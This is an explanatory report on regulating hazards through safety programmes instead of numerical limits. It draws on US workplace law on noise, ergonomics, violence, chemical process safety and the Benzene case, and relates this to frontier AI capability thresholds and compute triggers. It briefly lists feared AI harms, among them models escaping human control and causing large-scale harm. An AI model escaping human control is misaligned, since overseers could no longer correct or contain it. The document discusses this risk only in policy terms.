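# Process-based safety duties versus capability thresholds for frontier AI

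## What are process duties, thresholds and dose-response relationships?

Safety laws control hazards in two main ways. Some set a numerical limit that an organisation must not exceed, such as a maximum noise level on a factory floor. Others require the organisation to run a programme to find and control its own hazards. A numerical limit works well when scientists know roughly how much exposure causes how much harm. For some hazards nobody knows this, and lawmakers must then ask whether the law can require good safety management instead, a question workplace regulators have worked on for fifty years. Governments that want to regulate the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models now face the same question, because nobody can yet say how much capability in a model leads to how much damage.

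### Duties to run a programme

A *process duty* is a legal obligation to run a safety programme rather than to meet a set number. A *safety programme* is the system of procedures, people and records that an organisation uses to manage its own hazards. The employer has to look for hazards, put controls in place, train the people at risk, keep records, and review the arrangement when conditions change. An inspector can enforce a number by taking a reading, but enforcing a process duty means judging whether the employer did all of this properly.

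Process duties differ in how much they spell out. The US noise standard for general industry, which the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces, at first required only a "continuing, effective hearing conservation program" for overexposed workers and did not define one. OSHA's *Occupational Noise Exposure; Hearing Conservation Amendment* (1981) added detailed requirements but left out construction and agriculture. An archived OSHA page, *What standards limit and control noise exposure?*, still lists no specific provisions for the programme that construction firms must run. A *general duty* is looser still. It is a broad legal obligation to keep people safe from serious hazards, and it names no specific measure or number. Some regulators demand a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A company that owes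 one must defend that conclusion as well as show that it followed its procedures.

### The three jobs of a threshold

A *threshold* is a stated level of something measurable at which a legal or voluntary consequence follows. Thresholds serve three purposes, and much of the dispute over numbers in safety law comes from confusing these purposes.

A *scope trigger* determines whom or what a rule covers. It can be based on company revenue or on *training compute*, the amount of computation used to train an AI model, measured in floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to be a model "with systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 such operations. This threshold determines who owes the duties and does not prohibit anyone from training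 a larger model.

An *action trigger* brings further duties into force without forbidding the activity. A *limit* is a level that nobody may lawfully exceed. For workplace hazards, the limit is usually an *exposure limit*, the legal maximum for a worker's exposure, which US federal law calls the permissible exposure limit.

These uses of a threshold require different amounts of knowledge. A scope trigger only has to sort cases roughly, since catching a few harmless ones just creates some unnecessary paperwork. A misplaced action trigger wastes effort or brings precautions too late. A limit has the most serious consequences, because conduct on one side becomes unlawful and conduct on the other is, in practice, treated as acceptable. The regulator therefore has to be able to defend where the limit is set. The objection that the science does not support an exact figure may be strong against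 a limit, but it has almost no force against a scope trigger. People also often make the opposite mistake of assuming that a number in a statute proves that somebody has worked out how much is too much.

### Dose and response

A *dose-response relationship* would justify a limit by showing how the probability or severity of harm changes with the amount of exposure. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses the concept to assess chemicals. EPA's *Conducting a Human Health Risk Assessment* explains that low doses may produce no response. At some level, effects begin to appear in a small fraction of the people or animals studied, and they typically become more frequent as the dose rises. The shape of the curve varies with the substance and the effect, so one chemical may have different curves for weight loss and death.

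A regulator cannot set a limit from the curve alone. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the US research agency that recommends exposure limits to OSHA, explains why in its 1998 review of the noise evidence, *Criteria for a Recommended Standard*. The regulator must first decide how much hearing loss counts as an impairment, and then what share of exposed workers it will allow to suffer one. Research can show how much hearing damage would result from each choice, but not which one to make.

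### Four ways the relationship fails

Some carcinogens have no safe level. NIOSH starts its carcinogen policy from the premise that there is "no known safe level of exposure to a carcinogen". EPA is more selective, and its 2005 guidelines recognise carcinogens with and without a dose below which no effect occurs. Where the biology points to no such dose, or where EPA knows too little about it, the agency usually draws a straight line from the lowest well-observed point down to zero:

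Cancer risk = exposure × slope factor

Some scientists strongly dispute that straight line, as EPA has acknowledged for radiation. But it is still a dose-response relationship, so a regulator who has settled on a tolerable risk can divide that risk by the slope to get an exposure limit. NIOSH does something close to this. It recommends a level that corresponds to one excess cancer in 10,000 workers over a 45-year working life, using the cautious end of the statistical range. It calls this level a starting point for control and urges employers to go lower. If the level is too low to measure, NIOSH uses the smallest amount that the method can quantify. A regulator can therefore set a limit even when no level is safe, though any limit above zero allows some harm.

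The trouble with repetitive work is that force, repetition and awkward posture act together. A wrist movement that does no damage with a light tool may do a lot with a heavy one. Researchers have had some success combining these exposures on a single scale. *Association between work-related biomechanical risk factors and the occurrence of carpal tunnel syndrome* pooled four studies that scored hand force and repetition on one index. Workers with moderate scores had 1.5 times the risk of carpal tunnel syndrome, a compressed nerve at the wrist, although the confidence interval (1.02 to 2.31) barely excludes no effect. Workers at or above the index's recommended limit had double the risk (1.46 to 2.82).

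*Action Levels for the Prevention of Work-Related Musculoskeletal Disorders* proposes numerical action levels, including a wrist speed of 20 degrees per second. Its statistical model predicts that slowing the most exposed group of men from 55 to 20 degrees per second could cut the prevalence of carpal tunnel syndrome from 18% to 1%. This prediction is based on observed differences between groups, and nobody has tested it by slowing the work down. High wrist speeds also tend to come with other harmful exposures, so it is hard to know how much of the benefit would come from slowing the wrist alone. A relationship doesn't have to be a straight line to be usable, as OSHA maintained against employers' witnesses in *Ergonomics Program* (2000), a rule on this kind of work. Interacting exposures make a numerical threshold harder to set, but it is sometimes still possible to set one.

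Harm that depends on other people's choices is different. A nurse's risk of assault may rise with night shifts or with working alone, but the injury happens only if a patient or visitor decides to attack, and a determined attacker can work around precautions. Misuse of a technology works the same way. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) points out that the danger from a capable AI model depends on the number, capacity and willingness of malicious actors and on how well society has prepared, as well as on what the model can do. Two identical models could therefore cause very different amounts of harm in different years, and better measurement of the models would not explain the difference.

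A regulator could try to set a numerical limit on the risk itself. Under US aviation guidance, for example, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Koessler and colleagues call such a limit a risk threshold. They consider it the ideal basis for decisions about AI in theory, but think current risk estimates are far too unreliable to use this way. For harms that depend on someone else's decision, a numerical limit is therefore still conceivable, but nobody can derive it from the amount of exposure alone.

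Finally, a dose-response relationship may exist even when regulators lack the data to establish it. EPA frequently has no human data and relies on animal experiments, often at doses well above those people encounter. It usually takes the highest dose at which the animals showed no adverse effect and divides it by uncertainty factors, generally 10 for the difference between animals and humans and another 10 for variation among humans, which makes the resulting reference dose a hundredth of the animal dose. Regulators can thus set a number on thin evidence if they accept a wide margin. But if no one has observed the effect of any dose, there is no figure to divide, and the regulator has to wait for evidence or regulate in some other way.

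### A worked example: the US noise standard

Noise is close to the best case for a numerical limit. OSHA wrote in 1981 that scientists had "well established" the dose-response relationships for hearing loss, though it conceded that precise relationships were lacking for stress-related illness such as high blood pressure. Yet the standard based on this evidence contains a process duty as well as numbers.

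The current text, section 1910.95 of title 29 of the Code of Federal Regulations, appears in eCFR's *Occupational noise exposure*. It measures sound in dBA, decibels with a correction for the frequencies that harm or irritate people less. The scale is logarithmic, so an increase of 3 decibels doubles the sound energy. The limit is an average of 90 dBA over eight hours, and louder noise is lawful for shorter periods. The permitted hours T at a sound level L are:

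T = 8 / 2^((L − 90)/5)

Each extra 5 decibels halves the permitted time, so a worker may spend 8 hours at 90 dBA but only 4 hours at 95 dBA. The employer calculates the noise dose by dividing the hours a worker spends at each level by the hours permitted at that level, then adding the fractions. For example, two hours at 95 dBA use half of the allowance and four hours at 90 dBA use the other half, so the remaining two hours of an eight-hour shift must be quiet.

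A dose of 100% is the limit. A dose of 50%, equivalent to an eight-hour average of 85 dBA, is the action trigger (the standard's "action level"). The calculation for a steady noise over an eight-hour shift is as follows:

| Sound level | T (hours) | Dose over 8 hours | Hearing programme? | Above the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 dBA | 32 | 25% | No | No |
| 85 dBA | 16 | 50% | Yes | No |
| 87 dBA | 12.1 | 66% | Yes | No |
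| 90 dBA | 8 | 100% | Yes | No |
| 95 dBA | 4 | 200% | Yes | Yes |

The employer of the worker at 87 dBA breaks no limit and need not make the machinery quieter. But it must monitor her exposure and tell her the result, test her hearing within six months and every year after that, offer her free hearing protectors, train her annually and keep the records. If a yearly test shows that her hearing has worsened by an average of 10 decibels or more at the three frequencies the standard specifies, the employer must tell her in writing within 21 days. Unless a physician finds that work played no part, it must also fit her with protectors and make sure she wears them. For the worker who spends the whole shift at 95 dBA, the employer must first use whatever engineering or administrative controls are feasible, and may use protectors only for the noise those controls don't remove.

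OSHA arrived at this mixture because it could not settle the exposure limit. The hearings on its 1974 proposal for a revised standard brought much controversy over alternative limits and whether industry could meet and afford them, but few participants challenged the idea of a programme. In 1981 the agency adopted the programme and put off a decision on the 90 dBA limit, which still stands. It reasoned that the protection a programme gives "does not depend upon a determination of an appropriate exposure level". By its count, 2.9 million production workers had average exposures above 90 dBA and another 2.3 million had exposures between 85 and 90 dBA.

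OSHA's hearing programme is a weaker precedent for replacing a number with a programme than it looks, because it still relied on a number, 85 dBA, to determine which workers it protects. OSHA also said that it did not regard a programme alone as the solution. Workers dislike hearing protectors, the devices often block less sound in use than their manufacturers claim, and permanent damage can occur before a hearing test detects it.

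The limit does not guarantee safety either. OSHA relied on estimates that 21 to 29% of workers would suffer a material hearing impairment because of noise after a working lifetime at 90 dBA, and 10 to 15% would at 85 dBA. NIOSH recommends a limit of 85 dBA and would halve the permitted time for every 3-decibel increase instead of every 5. At 95 dBA, this would allow about 48 minutes of exposure, compared with four hours under OSHA's formula.

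The evidence has also improved less than one might expect, because a successful safety programme can make risk estimates harder to refine. When NIOSH revisited the estimates for noise in 1997, it used surveys from 1968 to 1971. So many American workers had worn hearing protectors since the early 1980s that newer data could no longer show cleanly how a given level of noise affects hearing.

### The terms in frontier AI

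A *frontier developer* is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, though the exact definition depends on the law. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues listed the harms that people fear most from such models: criminals using them for cyberattacks, terrorists using them to acquire biological weapons and, more speculatively at the time, models escaping human control and causing large-scale harm on their own. Many frontier developers publish a *safety framework*, a document that describes how they assess and control severe risks from their models.

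Most frameworks centre on *capability thresholds*, which are described model abilities at which the developer or the law requires stronger safeguards. The descriptions are usually in words. For example, a 2023 US executive order referred to models that could substantially lower the barrier for non-experts to make or acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Training compute is far easier to measure, but *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes it as a proxy for capability, which is in turn a proxy for risk. Koessler and colleagues therefore want to use compute only as an initial filter (a scope trigger in the terms above) and capability thresholds as the main trigger for safeguards. They would let a developer whose model crosses a capability threshold go ahead once adequate safeguards are in place. Without those safeguards the developer would have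 to hold back, so the threshold would change from an action trigger to a limit.

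## How does workplace safety law handle hazards that have no exposure limit?

US federal law limits workers' daily noise exposure but sets no limit on how much they may lift. The most ambitious attempt to regulate physical strain at work was OSHA's ergonomics standard of November 2000. It covered work that injures people through repetition, force, awkward posture, vibration or pressure against hard surfaces. These injuries, known as *musculoskeletal disorders*, affect muscles, nerves, tendons, joints or spinal discs, and include low back pain and carpal tunnel syndrome. According to OSHA, employers were reporting nearly 600,000 cases a year serious enough to cause time off work.

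The standard set no maximum weight, speed or number of repetitions. It required employers to run a safety programme for jobs that had already hurt someone and that involved more than a stated amount of strain. OSHA expected it to cover 6.1 million employers and 102 million workers, and to make employers control the hazards in about 18 million jobs over ten years. The agency estimated annual costs of $4.5 billion and benefits of $9.1 billion. Congress repealed the standard before any employer had to comply, but the rulemaking left an unusually full record of the arguments for and against regulating without a limit.

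### The ergonomics rule's action trigger

Every covered employer had to tell its workers about these disorders and how to report them. It had no further duties until a job met both parts of the action trigger.

One part was an injury. A worker had to suffer a work-related disorder that led to time off, restricted duties or medical treatment beyond first aid, or have symptoms that lasted seven days after she reported them. The employer then had to compare her job with the Basic Screening Tool, a list of exposures in the standard. The job met the trigger if, on one or more days a week, it routinely involved a listed exposure relevant to the injured part of her body. East Carolina University's *Basic Screening Tool* (2019) reproduces the entries for repetition and force:

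| Exposure | Screening level |
|---|---|
| Repeated motion | The same motion every few seconds, or a cycle of motions more than twice a minute, for more than 2 hours in a row |
| Keyboard or mouse | More than 4 hours a day |
| Lifting | More than 75 lb (34 kg) at any one time, or more than 55 lb (25 kg) more than 10 times a day |
| Lifting below the knees, above the shoulders or at arm's length | More than 25 lb (11 kg) more than 25 times a day |
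| Pushing or pulling | More than 20 lb of initial force for more than 2 hours a day |
| Gripping | An unsupported object of 10 lb (4.5 kg) or more per hand for more than 2 hours a day |

The entries also covered posture. A Teamsters union fact sheet gives the example of working with the hands above the head for more than two hours.

Suppose a warehouse worker lifts 60 lb boxes 15 times a day and reports back pain that lasts more than a week. If the work caused the pain, her job meets the trigger, because she lifts more than 55 lb more than ten times a day. If a colleague gets the same injury from lifting 50 lb boxes, and nothing else in his job is on the list, the employer does not have to provide a programme for him. If nobody who handles the 60 lb boxes reports an injury, the employer may leave that job unchanged.

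OSHA compared this trigger to the action levels in its standards for airborne chemicals, which require monitoring and training at exposures well below the legal limit. The comparison is only partly right, because a chemical action level applies before anyone falls ill, whereas the ergonomics trigger applied only after an injury and had no legal limit above it. Unions and some employers objected to waiting for an injury. A safety manager at a construction company said at the hearings that this was "heading backwards in terms of prevention".

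OSHA replied that analysing every job, including those that had never caused an injury, could waste effort. It cited an estimate that three-quarters of manufacturers with fewer than 11 employees would have almost no such injuries in six years. Doctors had testified that early symptoms are usually reversible, so OSHA counted symptoms that persisted for seven days as an injury.

Other employers thought a single injury was too little to act on, since the cause might be one worker's susceptibility rather than the job. OSHA answered that the first worker could be permanently disabled while it waited for a second injury.

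The injury requirement partly made up for the missing dose-response curve. OSHA could not predict which of the jobs above the screening levels would cause injuries, so it relied on reports from jobs where injuries had already occurred. A regulator can safely rely on injury reports only when the early harms are frequent enough to notice and mild enough to reverse.

### What the employer then had to do

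If a job met the trigger, the employer had to set up an ergonomics programme for that job and every identical job on the site. OSHA's published standard set a deadline for each step, counted from the day the employer determined that the job met the trigger.

*Injury management* began within 7 days. The employer had to give the injured worker free access to a health professional and follow any work restrictions the professional thought necessary. A worker on lighter duties kept all of her pay, and a worker sent home kept at least 90% of it, for up to 90 days. If the injured worker disagreed with the employer's choice of professional, she could get a second opinion at the employer's expense, and a third professional settled any disagreement between the first two.

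The employer had 30 days to put someone in charge of the programme, give that person the authority and resources to run it, and give workers a way to take part.

The employer had to begin a *job hazard analysis* within 60 days. This meant talking to the people who did the job, watching them work, and assessing how strong, frequent and prolonged each exposure was. The employer could use one of the scoring tools listed in the standard, hire a trained ergonomist, or choose any other reasonable method that suited the job. If the analysis found no hazard, the employer did not have to change the work.

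If the analysis did find a hazard, the employer had 90 days to introduce *initial controls* that substantially reduced the exposure, and generally two years to introduce permanent ones. It had to ask workers for suggestions. Under the standard, engineering changes, such as a redesigned workstation, were preferred, but the employer could also change how people worked or when they were scheduled. It could rely on protective equipment alone only where no other control was feasible.

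The employer had to *train* the affected workers and their supervisors within 90 days and again every three years. At least every three years, it also had to *evaluate the programme* by asking workers whether it was effective, checking that it was finding and addressing hazards, and looking for results such as fewer or less severe injuries. The employer had to promptly correct any deficiencies the evaluation found.

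An employer could use a "Quick Fix" for isolated problems, meaning no more than one such injury in the job and no more than two on the site in the previous 18 months. It still had to look after the injured worker and consult her colleagues, but it did not need the full programme if it controlled the hazard within 90 days and confirmed this within another 30.

### When the employer had done enough

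Many employers had complained that the proposed rule would never let them know when they had complied. In the final version, OSHA added what it called compliance endpoints. An employer could satisfy the duty to control a hazard in any of these ways:

- It could reduce the hazard until it was no longer reasonably likely to cause a disorder that needed work restrictions or treatment beyond first aid.
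- It could bring the exposure below the levels in the listed scoring tools.
- If it could do neither, it had to reduce the hazard as far as feasible, and check at least every three years whether further controls had become feasible.

OSHA claimed that these endpoints would let employers "tell with certainty" whether they had done enough. That was fair for the scoring tools, but the terms "reasonably likely" and "feasible" still left much open to dispute.

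Another injury in the same job was not in itself a violation, but the employer then had to check that its controls were working and look for new hazards. Once exposures fell below the screening levels, the employer could end the programme for that job as long as it maintained the controls and related training.

The ergonomics rule therefore put numbers at the start and end of a process duty, but none of them was an exposure limit. An employer could lawfully keep a job above the screening levels indefinitely if nobody reported an injury or if no feasible change would reduce the exposure.

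### The dispute over how much is too much

The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, argued that OSHA could not regulate a risk that its own experts could not measure. Quoting their testimony from earlier enforcement cases, the Chamber said they could not state with certainty how much risk came with different levels of strain, or define "awkward posture" and "high force" precisely. In a case against a tyre maker, two of them had described the stresses in the same jobs inconsistently. The delivery company UPS accused OSHA of assuming that "any increment of human muscle usage is harmful", which would leave no obvious limit to what OSHA could regulate.

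OSHA answered in the preamble that most exposure-response relationships do not show a single level that separates risk from no risk. But many studies sort workers into low, medium and high exposure groups. From such studies, a regulator can argue for setting the limit at the lowest exposure where risk is visibly above normal, and revise it if later studies find harm at lower exposures.

The American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists, a private professional body that recommends exposure limits, had just proposed one for hand activity. OSHA pointed out that the conference had used essentially the same studies that were available to OSHA. This undercut the claim that nobody could derive a limit from the evidence. The proposed limit covered only the hand and wrist, not the back or shoulders. The pooled studies of carpal tunnel syndrome described in the previous section have since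 given it some support.

Armstrong and colleagues (1987) divided 652 workers into four groups by how forceful and repetitive their work was. The odds of tendinitis in the hand or wrist were 29 times higher among workers whose jobs were high in both than among those whose jobs were low in both. This gave OSHA strong evidence that the most demanding jobs are harmful, but it did not show where between the extremes the danger begins.

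A 1991 study by Punnett and colleagues of back disorders in car assembly workers had the same problem. The odds of a back disorder were 4.9 times as high with mild bending, and 5.7 times as high with severe bending, as with no bending. The confidence intervals were wide (1.4 to 17.4 and 1.6 to 20.4) and overlapped almost completely. The study was good evidence that bending injures backs, but it gave hardly any basis for saying how far a worker can safely bend.

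Critics also pointed out that many of the studies measured exposure and injury at the same time, which makes cause and effect harder to separate, and that several ignored stress and other psychological factors. OSHA conceded some of these weaknesses in individual studies but found the evidence as a whole convincing. It added that studies of current workers can underestimate the harm because they leave out people whose injuries have already forced them out of their jobs.

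OSHA also denied that it needed a precise estimate. It relied on court rulings that allow it to act without scientific certainty, and argued that disagreement among experts did not justify more delay while so many workers were getting hurt. Some of the groups that complained that the rule was vague also complained that it was "one size fits all". OSHA said it had chosen general language so that employers could adapt their programmes to their own workplaces.

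Both sides had a point about the science. The critics were right that the studies could not locate a boundary between safe and unsafe lifting. That matters less for an action trigger than for a limit, but it still mattered here because this trigger could require an employer to go beyond examining a job and redesign it, provide new training and protect workers' pay for months. Regulators need better evidence for where they set an action trigger when it imposes more duties.

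Businesses also objected to the programme itself. The Forum for a Responsible Ergonomics Standard, a business coalition, accused OSHA of "elevating form over function". OSHA recorded the coalition's warning that an employer with falling injury rates could break the law just by leaving out a required element. Dow Chemical objected that a programme could contain every element and still miss hazards. OSHA responded by listing results that an employer could use to show that its programme worked, and by letting employers keep existing programmes that had the basic elements and were demonstrably effective. It projected that the standard would prevent about half of injuries on average, and never claimed that a compliant programme would prevent them all.

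The evidence for these hopes was uneven. OSHA pointed to 13 companies that had adopted ergonomics programmes to settle earlier enforcement cases, but acknowledged that only five had consistently reported their numbers or rates of disorders. All five had fewer lost workdays, but companies with good results may have been more willing to report them.

### Repeal and the turn to guidelines

Congress repealed the standard under the Congressional Review Act, a 1996 law that lets it cancel a recent regulation by simple majority. The Senate voted 56 to 44 on 6 March 2001, the House voted 223 to 206 the next day, and President George W. Bush signed the repeal on 20 March. The standard had taken effect in January, but employers' first duties would not have begun until October, so nobody knows whether it would have prevented half of these injuries or what it would have cost.

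The repeal was a political decision that did not resolve the scientific dispute, since a resolution under the Act cancels a rule without making any findings. Opponents had attacked the standard's evidence, its cost and its pay protection, which many saw as an intrusion on state workers' compensation schemes. John Boehner, then a Republican congressman, called it "unworkable, excessive regulation", according to the equipment supplier BHS.

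OSHA could still legally issue an ergonomics rule that differs sufficiently from the repealed one, though it has not done so. The Act forbids an agency to reissue a rule in substantially the same form unless Congress passes a new law that allows it. BHS therefore overstates the law when it writes that the repeal blocked federal ergonomics standards "in perpetuity". OSHA can also still penalise employers for serious strain hazards under the general duty clause, which the next section covers.

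In April 2002 OSHA announced that it would rely mainly on voluntary guidelines for particular industries. It said it preferred guidelines to another rule because the exposure-response relationship was not well understood, some exposures were hard to measure, and a single rule could hardly prescribe remedies for so many kinds of work.

The 2002 statement was a political reversal of the 2000 preamble, since a new administration had taken office. The evidence had not become weaker. A second review by the National Academy of Sciences, which some critics had asked OSHA to wait for, came out in January 2001 and again linked these disorders to physical work. OSHA's 2000 statement that more strain causes more injury is also compatible with its 2002 statement that nobody knew the shape of the curve relating strain to injury. The agency had changed its mind about whether the first statement was enough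 to justify a binding rule.

### California's duty on nearly every employer

California already had a way to regulate strain and most other hazards without setting a limit for each. Since 1991, section 3203 of title 8 of the California Code of Regulations has required nearly every employer in the state to have a written Injury and Illness Prevention Program. The duty applies as soon as a business has employees, even if nobody has been hurt and no exposure has reached a stated level.

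The employer must name the people responsible for the programme, make sure that workers follow safe practices, and let them report hazards without fear of reprisal. It must inspect the workplace when it sets up the programme, at scheduled intervals afterwards, and whenever it introduces new equipment or learns of a hazard it had missed. It must also investigate injuries, train workers and, in most cases, keep records of inspections and training for at least a year.

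The central duty is to correct unsafe conditions "in a timely manner based on the severity of the hazard". If an imminent danger cannot be removed at once, the employer must move everyone out except the people needed to fix it, and give those people the necessary protection. The regulation does not define how severe a hazard must be to require correction, or how quickly the employer must fix a moderate one. If a warehouse owner's inspections show that workers are straining their backs, the owner must act, even though section 3203 sets no maximum weight for lifting.

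This regulation supplements California's numerical limits. An employer with a solvent in the air must both run the programme and keep the solvent below its exposure limit. California also has a separate standard for repetitive motion injuries, which applies once more than one worker doing identical work is diagnosed with such an injury within 12 months. Like the federal ergonomics rule, it uses actual injuries as a trigger, but it has no list of screening levels.

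### A hazard with no dose

Violence is harder to set an exposure limit for than lifting, because it has no measurable quantity like weight or number of repetitions. California's Senate Bill 553, whose main duties took effect on 1 July 2024, requires most employers to have a written workplace violence prevention plan. The law covers attacks by strangers, customers or patients, current or former colleagues, and people who have a personal relationship with a worker.

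The law adapts the general programme to a hazard that depends on someone else's decision. Employers must involve workers in writing the plan and explain how to report a threat and get help in an emergency. Employers must also look for hazards specific to the workplace and correct them in a timely manner. For a late-night shop, this could mean better lighting, less cash in the till or a second person on the shift. Employers must train workers when they introduce the plan and every year after that.

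The definition of workplace violence includes threats as well as attacks, even when nobody is injured. Employers must record each incident in a log, investigate it, and keep the log for five years. They must review the plan every year, after an incident, and whenever they notice a deficiency. Employers can use the log to see whether threats cluster at one entrance or on one shift, which is often enough to choose a precaution, even though they cannot use it to estimate how likely the next attack is.

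The statute exempts workplaces that are closed to the public and have fewer than ten people working at any one time, as long as the employer complies with the general programme rule. It also exempts most healthcare facilities because they already had their own violence standard. These rules determine which workplaces the law covers without measuring how dangerous they are, so lawmakers did not need to know the probability of an assault to write them.

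### Process Safety Management

Explosions and toxic releases are too rare and too severe for a rule to take effect only after the first injury, as the ergonomics rule did. OSHA's 1992 Process Safety Management standard (29 CFR 1910.119) applies once a process involves a set quantity of a dangerous chemical. The threshold is 1,500 lb (680 kg) for chlorine, 100 lb for phosgene, which is much more toxic, and 10,000 lb for most flammable gases and liquids.

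An exposure limit cannot control the risk of a sudden release. For chlorine, for example, OSHA sets a ceiling of 1 part per million in the air that workers breathe, and scientists understand reasonably well what the gas does to the lungs. But a plant can stay below that ceiling every day until a corroded pipe bursts. The risk of a burst depends on the plant's design, maintenance and staff, and an inspector cannot determine it by measuring any single quantity. The 1,500 lb figure indicates only that a release could be very serious.

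Once a process is covered, all the employer's duties are process-based. The employer must compile information on the chemicals, technology and equipment. A team that includes someone with experience of the process then carries out a *process hazard analysis*, a systematic study of what could go wrong and what the consequences would be. The standard lists acceptable methods, including a fault tree, in which the team starts from an accident and works backwards through the combinations of failures that could cause it. The employer must resolve the team's recommendations promptly, document what it has done, and have a team update the analysis at least every five years.

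Other duties keep the analysis tied to how the plant actually runs. The employer must write operating procedures, train operators and contractors, and inspect and test critical equipment. Before changing a chemical, a machine or a procedure, it must consider the effect on safety, which is called *management of change*. It must begin investigating any serious accident or near miss within 48 hours and audit its own compliance every three years.

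A plant may hold a thousand times this quantity of chlorine if it fulfils the duties. A plant with slightly less than 1,500 lb is still dangerous but falls outside this standard. The threshold gives companies a reason to store less of a dangerous chemical, which usually reduces the possible damage. It can also tempt them to stay just under it without making the process any safer.

| Rule | Trigger | Main duties | Endpoint |
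|---|---|---|---|
| Federal ergonomics rule (repealed 2001) | A reported injury in a job above a screening level | Analyse the job, control hazards, train, manage injuries, evaluate | Hazard controlled, exposure below the listed tools' levels, or reduced as far as feasible with later checks |
| California's general programme rule | Having employees | Inspect, correct hazards, investigate injuries, train, keep records | None; the duty continues |
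| California's violence rule | Having employees, with some exemptions | Write a plan, correct hazards, log and investigate incidents, train, review yearly | None; the duty continues |
| Process Safety Management | A listed quantity of a chemical | Analyse the process, maintain equipment, control changes, investigate, audit | None while the quantity remains on site |

The ergonomics rule, which Congress repealed, was the most specific of these rules about when an employer had done enough. Under the others, an inspector, and sometimes a judge, decides whether a correction was timely or an analysis thorough. That vagueness may have helped them last, because none of them commits the regulator to a figure for how much of the hazard is harmful. The ergonomics rule's screening levels looked like such a figure, although OSHA used them only to choose which jobs to examine. Cost and reach also mattered,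 since the ergonomics rule covered millions of workplaces while Process Safety Management applies to far fewer industrial sites.

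## Can a safety duty be enforced without a number?

In US law, a regulator must prove a great deal before it may set an exposure limit, but an inspector then only has to show that an employer exceeded it. Under a general duty, the regulator needs no evidence in advance, but in every case it must prove that there was a hazard and that the employer could have reduced it. British law also imposes a general duty, but there the employer must prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

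### The Benzene case

Benzene, a solvent and a component of petrol, causes leukaemia. In 1978 OSHA lowered the exposure limit from 10 parts per million (ppm) of air to 1 ppm. The workers known to have developed leukaemia had mostly breathed much more than 10 ppm. OSHA reasoned that nobody had found a safe level for any carcinogen, so the limit should be as low as industry could technically and economically achieve.

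An appeals court rejected the new limit, and the U.S. Supreme Court agreed by five votes to four in *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), usually called the Benzene case. Justice Stevens wrote the leading opinion for a plurality of four. He started from the statute, which defines a safety standard as a rule "reasonably necessary or appropriate to provide safe or healthful employment". He argued that a workplace can be safe without being risk-free, since people accept some risk whenever they drive a car. OSHA therefore had to find that workers faced a significant risk at 10 ppm and that a lower limit would reduce it, but the agency had assumed this instead of showing it.

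Stevens illustrated "significant" with two examples. If the odds of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water were one in a billion, the risk would clearly not be significant. If regularly breathing petrol vapour containing 2% benzene killed one person in a thousand, a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant. The two risks differ by a factor of a million, and the plurality left OSHA to decide where between them a risk becomes significant. OSHA has since used one death in a thousand over a 45-year working life as its guide. NIOSH's target for carcinogens is ten times stricter.

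The plurality wrote that the requirement was "not a mathematical straitjacket", and it allowed OSHA to make cautious assumptions as long as reputable research supported them. Justice Marshall, writing for the four dissenters, objected that workers would still bear the burden of medical uncertainty, because a hazard nobody could quantify would remain uncontrolled. The ruling mainly delayed the benzene limit. OSHA estimated the risk, found it significant, and adopted the same 1 ppm limit in 1987.

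OSHA must find a significant risk before it issues a standard, even if the standard imposes a process duty rather than a numerical limit. The statutory definition of a standard covers programmes as well as limits, so OSHA had to make this finding before it issued the ergonomics rule that Congress later repealed. The requirement applies to the agency but not to legislatures, so it did not apply to California's statute on workplace violence.

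### The court ruling against 428 limits

Most US exposure limits have never had to pass the Benzene test. In 1971 OSHA adopted several hundred of them under a temporary power to take over existing standards without a hearing. Most of the figures came from a 1968 table by the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists, according to the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission's *Senco Products, Inc*. OSHA issued only 24 standards for individual substances and three broader health standards under the normal procedure before 1989, according to ELR's *AFL-CIO v. OSHA* (1992).

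In 1989 the agency tried to catch up with a single rule on 428 substances. It tightened 212 limits, set 164 new ones, raised one and left 51 unchanged, according to OSHA (1993). Industry groups challenged some limits as too strict, while the AFL-CIO, the main US union federation, challenged others as too weak.

The federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit struck down OSHA's entire 1989 rule in 1992. Judge Fay wrote that OSHA could deal with many substances in one rulemaking, but that it needed evidence for each of them. For many substances, OSHA had described the illnesses they could cause without estimating how likely workers were to develop them at the existing limit. It had also applied safety factors without explaining how it chose their size. The union had gone to court for stricter limits, but OSHA has enforced the older ones since 22 March 1993, according to NOAA's *Federal Occupation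 Safety and Health Standards*. Substances first covered by the 1989 rule lost their limits altogether.

Many limits in force in 2026 are therefore based on judgements made in 1968 or earlier, and OSHA acknowledges that many are out of date. Replacing them is slow. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2012 that since 1981 OSHA had taken more than seven years on average to issue a standard, and 19 years in one case. New limits must meet a demand for evidence that the old ones never met, so the demand has had the perverse effect of keeping the old limits in force.

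### What OSHA must prove under the general duty clause

For a hazard without a standard, OSHA relies on the general duty clause of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970. The clause requires employers to keep the workplace free of "recognized hazards" that are causing or likely to cause death or serious physical harm. An employer that contests a citation goes before an administrative judge and then the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, an independent tribunal. The commission's decisions in Open Casebook's *OSHA Special Problems I* set out four things that OSHA must prove:

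- A condition or activity in the workplace presented a hazard to employees.
- The employer or its industry recognised the hazard.
- The hazard was causing, or likely to cause, death or serious physical harm.
- Feasible means existed to eliminate the hazard or materially reduce it.

OSHA must also define the hazard specifically enough for the employer to know what it was supposed to control. Under the clause, a precaution counts as economically feasible unless it would clearly threaten the employer's survival, so a profitable company can rarely object to a remedy's cost. OSHA's usual difficulty is proving that the remedy would work.

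An inspector enforcing a standard has an easier task because the regulator has already established the hazard for the whole country. The inspector only has to show that the standard applied, that the employer broke it, that workers were exposed, and that the employer knew or should have known the facts.

### Strain injuries in a bakery and in nursing homes

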